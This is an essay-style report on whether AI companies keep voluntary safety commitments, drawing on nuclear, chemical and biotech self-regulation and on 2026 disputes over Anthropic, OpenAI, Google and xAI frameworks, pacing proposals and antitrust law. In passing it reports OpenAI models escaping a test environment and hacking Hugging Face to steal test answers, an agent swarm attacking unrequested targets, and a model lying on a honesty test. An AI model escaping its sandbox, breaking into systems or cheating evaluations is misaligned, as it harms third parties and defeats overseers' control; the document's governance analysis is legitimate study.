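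Besides embarrassment, utilities face financial pressure, according to Devanney, a blogger scornful of the official nuclear regulator. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the plants in effect insure one another, so each utility may have to pay for an accident at another's plant. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is hardly voluntary in practice, even though the law doesn't require it.

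The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The record since then looks good. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes a presidential commission that credited INPO with part of a large fall in emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO is the best-known success of self-regulation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the best-known failure, in the chemical industry. Every American nuclear utility is subject to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about concentrated industries in general. Rees's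 interviews, well over a hundred of them, are good evidence of how INPO works but weaker evidence of how much it improved safety beyond what the NRC would have required.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, found that offshore drilling had no equivalent of INPO. The industry's safety standards came from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also its chief lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The government copied them into its regulations. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. INPO, by contrast, stays out of policymaking, according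 to Place. An AI standards body that also lobbied for its members would have the same conflict of interest as the American Petroleum Institute.

The commission also describes a military that restrained itself. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a certification system called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office enforces the rules. When the commission reported, the Navy had lost no certified submarines. But SUBSAFE protects the Navy's own crews and ships, so it is weak evidence that a military would keep to limits that protect other people.

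### Inspections and threats

INPO and Responsible Care differ in so many ways that two cases can't show which difference mattered. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied many more cases. They examined which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

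The finding about threats seems to contradict the idea that a background threat makes firms behave, but both could be true if a threat mainly affects whether a firm signs. A firm that signs to remove a threat may have little reason to comply afterwards, whereas repeated inspections keep up the pressure. If so, the worst way for a government to get an AI pledge would be to threaten a law and then never check whether the firm keeps its pledge.

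Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their result on poor compliers also makes it unwise to judge a pledge by its most conscientious signatory.

### Asilomar

Scientists have restrained themselves too. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria altered in this way might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that called for stricter containment of riskier experiments.

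The researchers competed for discoveries and prizes, so competition alone doesn't rule out a pause. But this pause lasted only seven months, and experiments postponed until 1975 were still worth doing. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of their leaders knew one another.

Public money also paid for most of the research. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued guidelines for the laboratories it supported, and a scientist who ignored them could lose grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients abroad without approval, and he lost some of his grants as a result. The guidelines did not bind companies that used only private money.

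Frontier AI companies are in that last position because investors and customers fund them. Their chip and data-centre suppliers are the closest equivalent to the NIH, but they make money by selling more.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

AI resembles nuclear power in having a small number of companies. Six signed the September accord, far fewer than the 26 nuclear utilities in INPO. They also share a reputation to some extent. Place says that a significant event at any nuclear plant creates problems for the entire industry, and a disaster caused by one company's model would probably do the same in AI. But the chemical industry also had a shared reputation, and that wasn't enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

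AI governance lacks most of the legal and financial backing that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had. No American statute gives a regulator the powers over frontier AI that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear plants, although the European Union can levy fines. No law makes AI companies pay for one another's accidents, as nuclear utilities must, so they lack the utilities' financial reason to inspect their rivals.

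Trade secrets would also be an obstacle to peer inspection. Oil executives raised this concern about copying INPO, according to World Nuclear News. INPO now has the same problem with start-ups designing new reactors, and Place told Gallier that it is drafting nondisclosure agreements, which it needs before it can talk to some of them. AI companies resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the old utilities, because their training methods are among their most valuable assets.

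A more basic objection is that none of these industries was racing for a decisive lead. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so one that shut a reactor for extra maintenance was unlikely to lose much business to a rival. No utility could permanently put all the others out of business by running its reactors well, but an AI company may believe that its next model could do roughly that to its competitors. If it is right, it will no longer need the industry's good reputation or worry about its place in next year's ranking.

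This is a good reason not to treat INPO as a blueprint, but it doesn't support weaker frameworks. Chemical companies weren't competing for a decisive lead, and Responsible Care still failed to make them cleaner. AI companies under similar terms would presumably do worse.

The objection is also weaker where sharing information doesn't affect who is ahead. INPO sends people to the Shidao Bay reactors in China several times a year, despite the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments, because poor performance anywhere can hurt American plants. AI companies could similarly exchange reports of accidents or attempted thefts of model weights, but they seem much less likely to let a rival's engineers watch a training run.

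| Case | Sanction | Outside inspection | Regulator behind it | Shared reputation | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Expulsion, unused as of 2000 | None required | None enforcing the codes | Strong | No benefit for pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Certification a condition of membership | Third-party certifiers | None enforcing the codes | Strong | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents |
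| INPO | Peer pressure, loss of insurance, referral to the NRC | Teams of industry experts, about every two years | NRC, which can close plants | Very strong | Much better safety record, but no non-members for comparison |
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Loss of public grants from 1976 | Limited | NIH, as funder | Strong among scientists | Pause largely held for seven months, then gave way to rules |

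## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of their easier promises. When a harder promise was about to apply, they occasionally held a model back, but more often they disputed what the promise meant, rewrote it or withdrew it. Outsiders have to judge this mostly from what the companies publish, because the AI industry has no equivalent of the inspection teams that INPO sends to nuclear plants.

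### What the scorecards measure

Wang and colleagues gave 16 companies an average score of 53% on the White House commitments. Scores varied widely, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple, the last to sign, at 13%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

To get these figures, the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. A company that published no evidence therefore earned no point, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. This matters most for model weights, because publishing details of how they are guarded may help a thief. Some signatories also barely develop models and have few weights to guard.

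The test can also overstate companies' compliance. A company that publishes a convincing account of its practices gets the point whether or not its staff follow them. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses that might have contradicted the company's account. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Researchers could use federal emissions data to check whether members of Responsible Care ran cleaner plants, but nobody has comparable data on AI companies.

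In December 2025 another group of researchers graded the promises themselves, scoring 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework came first with 34%, Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers also found that many commitments were too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

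The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, grading nine companies in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, had seven experts assign the grades using public evidence and a company survey. In the summer edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence. One reviewer founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of departing from its own framework, so the panel was not entirely detached from the disputes it was judging.

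Averaging these results would be meaningless because they measure different things. A company's score for its framework doesn't show whether the company followed it, so one that scored 8% could still have kept every commitment. The index grades companies partly on things they never promised, such as their models' results on safety benchmarks. Even scorecards that cover the same subject use different standards. The institute's panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, some months after the other researchers had given an earlier version 34%.

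### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier AI company. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

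Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote contained an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

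Anthropic's record in the first year was good but not perfect. In October 2024 it disclosed four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

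The promises became more demanding in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy made it build them, which is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of launching the model. In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights, a revision the company called minor.

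By February 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own to an acceptable level. On February 10 the company announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

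Two weeks later, on February 24, version 3.0 of the policy removed both that threshold and the promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping by this stage, but the American government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. And some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

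These reasons rested on a collective-action problem. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. But the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would eventually put the company at too great a disadvantage.

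### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest and include keeping the existing ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now mainly recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding, and to grade its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and why it decided to go ahead with them. Williams and Freund welcome these reports. When they wrote, no other frontier company produced such reports in a structured way. Outside experts have to review a report only when a model is extremely capable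 and Anthropic has heavily redacted the text.

Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on what its competitors do. If a rival has more effective safeguards that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them. It will also try to follow its own recommendations for the industry if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. The old policy was also conditional, but it started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals didn't follow. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two companies in a stag hunt each wait for the other to hold back, both will race.

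| Version | Took effect | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Conditional safeguards and a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause, tests every six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Extra thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; roadmap and Risk Reports added |
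| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust can request external reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, was still current when the company last updated its policy page on December 2. Anthropic has met some of the new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic had compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who compete for rewards, though it ran the comparison itself.

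### A broken promise or a more honest policy?

Critics see the change as proof that a company will drop a promise once it starts to matter. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

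Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, share part of this criticism. They think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and never corrected them. In their view, a pause would have drawn public attention and perhaps made governments act. They don't expect the same effect from a Risk Report that concludes the danger is too high and then justifies releasing the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some cited competitors, although that doesn't prove they were following Anthropic.

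Still, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would put it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down how much its models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely.

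The best defence of the new policy comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if the people who decide whether a model is dangerous know that one answer will halt the company, their answer becomes less trustworthy.

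That is a strong argument against letting a company run its own tests, but a weaker one for removing the consequence. An outside tester with no stake in the launch would face much less of this pressure. Anthropic replied that few organisations were ready to do this testing. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could have helped create such organisations by committing to use them.

Anthropic says it never reached the point at which it had to pause, so "broken promise" isn't quite accurate. But a promise that a company can cancel shortly before it applies is not a credible commitment. The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour at ASL-3, which the company says it could implement at reasonable cost.

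In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down, although no promise obliged it to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models rather than a delay in training. The delay is evidence that a company can hold back by choice. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a loss, because its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much.

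### Who decides what a framework requires?

Anthropic changed its text openly. Other disputes in early 2026 concerned whether a company had followed a text that it hadn't yet changed.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Critics understood the framework to require special safeguards for any such model that OpenAI used widely inside the company, in case the model acted deceptively or sabotaged research. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not be adequate for the formal report on such safeguards.

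OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that this model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for that autonomy and relied on substitutes.

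The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, and therefore a new California law that requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had backed its judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

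Evidence in the system card casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have needed the government experts who were using it. But OpenAI had neither a good test of the ability nor an outside referee, and it resolved both uncertainties in favour of release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but OpenAI both drafted the text and chose how to interpret it.

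Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. On February 12, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations and found Deep Think safe. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

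The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Letting a model reason for longer can greatly raise its scores without changing the underlying model. If Google ran the extra evaluations before the release, it may have kept its promise without showing anyone. The account comes from the watchdog that made the complaint, and nobody with access to Google's records has ruled on it.

More precise wording would help, but it doesn't end such arguments. In August 2025 xAI adopted an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%. Because the rule included a number, outsiders could at least see the problem at once, whereas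 they had to interpret a policy document to follow the argument over OpenAI's wording.

In each of these cases, the company's interpretation prevailed by default because the model was already in use while critics were still arguing. The company could then revise the text. OpenAI, for example, said that future versions of its framework would state its intended meaning more explicitly, which would prevent the same complaint without adding any safeguard.

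In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached that level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which might exclude the ones these models had exploited. OpenAI didn't say whether the models had reached the level, and promised a technical report after a review.

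Two weeks later OpenAI applied the rule to a different model, Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI had released the model by September 4, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions, which somewhat disadvantaged customers who wanted them for legitimate defence.

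Astra is the clearest case of a framework holding back a frontier model. OpenAI interrupted work on a flagship product under a rule it had written when the danger was hypothetical. But the company was also under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in, which had just embarrassed it. OpenAI said the pause covered "certain frontier training", which is less than a halt to development. The company was also rewriting the framework during the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI decided when the rule applied, how much work to stop and when the safeguards were good enough.

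### Boards, trusts and safety committees

People inside a company could in principle make those decisions independently of the executives who want to launch. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, and shareholders usually gain when the company sells more.

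Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of the company's directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk rivals already create. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The trust could presumably hold up a model by refusing approval, but there is no public record of it doing so.

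The checks at other companies look weaker. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove that power. The institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure that ties release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

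Even formal authority may not be enough to restrain a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its employees. Employees can sometimes restrain a company by threatening to quit, but here their threat defeated the board that was supposed to restrain it.

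No board, trust or safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a release that a frontier company's executives wanted. Management announced the delays to Astra and to Anthropic's next model. OpenAI also pulled a release in late September over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*), but it is unclear whether anyone other than management made that decision.

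Employees may be better placed than directors to notice a breach. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff with ordinary clearance, lets them report suspected violations anonymously and has a third party check each year whether it has followed its main procedures. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Even at Anthropic, an employee whose objection is rejected can do little except leave. Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

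## Can rival AI companies slow down together?

On September 12, 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said within nine hours of one another that the industry should slow down. Less than three weeks later, their companies signed a joint commitment that did not limit how fast they could move. By early December, the clearest slowdown was a short one that Anthropic had imposed on itself.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

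Staff at the companies had raised the subject in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 62 from Meta. Some were executives, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration was already restricting models. The administration had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

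Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

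Elon Musk replied an hour later that "Dario is right", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. This is what we would expect from companies facing a growing threat of legislation, although Anthropic also asked for a law.

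David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it and Washington said it was a hoax. President Trump opposed federal legislation. News of an antitrust suit against four of the companies broke on September 21.

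Eight days later Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 the six companies and the force agreed on dates for carrying out the accord.

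### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps. The first was for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

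The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

Game theory predicts that an agreement to hold back will survive only if rivals detect cheating soon enough. Embedded evaluators help with this because a company can't hide a training run for long from people who work in the building. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have state authority, while an evaluator is at Anthropic because Anthropic allows it. Evaluators would do more for joint restraint if they could report a breach to rivals or a regulator, not only to the company's management.

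On November 30 Amodei followed with an outline for legislation, which Parekh summarises. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and rest on five principles:

1. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
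3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both positions, despite being critical of Anthropic's strategy as a whole. These positions make the outline look less like an attempt at regulatory capture, since a company hoping to escape strict rules would more likely want a weak federal law that overrode state laws.

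| Proposal | What companies have done | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has started working with them; OpenAI has promised to | A law, to cover every frontier company |
| Common safety standards | Signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly | Rivals, who have to agree on the content |
| Joint limits on the rate of progress | Several executives have endorsed the idea | Rivals, and government help with antitrust law |
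| Risk assessments before training and internal use | Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models | A law |
| Tests with the power to block a model | Some companies let a government centre test models before release | A law |
| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | Anthropic waits 14 days, as an experiment | A law setting 60 to 90 days at first |
| Thresholds that block training or deployment | Company safety frameworks, which companies can rewrite | A law |

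The waiting period is the only proposal with specific numbers, so it shows most clearly how far Anthropic will go alone. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use the model for safety and security work. If a law required a waiting period, Amodei would start with 60 to 90 days and let an agency increase that substantially.

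Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days if it takes six more generations of models to reach the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. On the same assumption, the legal version's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thought could make a great difference. The legal version might therefore achieve what his September essay asked for, but the voluntary one falls far short. Both totals are probably too high, because a company's researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

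### The antitrust obstacle

Under American law, the kind of agreement that would slow AI most reliably is also the most likely to be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If rival manufacturers agree to make fewer goods, or worse ones, customers lose much as they would from price-fixing. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether the companies had good reasons. For many other joint projects, they weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

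Under US antitrust law, an agreement between competitors is hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap engineering that endangered the public, but the Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they cited safety to defend an agreement not to train more capable models before a certain date.

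*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from milder forms of cooperation, such as testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even when these are demonstrably beneficial.

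A lawsuit made public in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of coordinating to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged harm falls on paid subscribers, who would presumably get worse models for their money than if the companies were racing.

To win such a case, plaintiffs have to prove that rivals had an agreement, not just that they behaved alike. The executives praised the same essay in public on the same day, which suggests that they held the same view, or wanted to appear to, but is weak evidence that they had promised one another anything. The plaintiffs would also find it hard to prove harm if the companies hadn't slowed down. The suit may still have an effect, whatever its merits. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times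 their losses, so company lawyers have a strong reason to keep executives from discussing training schedules with one another.

Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, accused the advertising company Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to stop competing on price. An AI executive who publicly named a date and a condition for slowing down would take a similar risk, even with a better motive.

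Whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, while Amodei said that some forms of coordination would require government support. Both can be right, because a company can hire evaluators, delay its own model or announce a waiting period without an exemption, but companies would need legal protection to agree among themselves on how fast to develop AI. They don't need an exemption to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government.

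The government could assure AI companies that it wouldn't challenge an agreed waiting period on antitrust grounds. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so one of the officials who would have to decide whether to object is already dealing with the companies. But assurances from the FTC wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could pass an exemption, or it could impose the waiting period itself, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

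Companies can also copy one another's safety measures without any agreement. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates name the practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. OpenAI's quick promise to take embedded evaluators suggests that copying can work when a measure is fairly easy to adopt. A company seems less likely to copy a long delay, since it could gain more by using the time to overtake its rival.

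### What the accord requires

The accord avoids most of the antitrust problem because it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. The first layer, a company's own controls, must cover both training and deployment and keep models from hacking other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the hacking clause with incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The other three layers are the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee. A company could pass every check while training new models as fast as its chips allowed.

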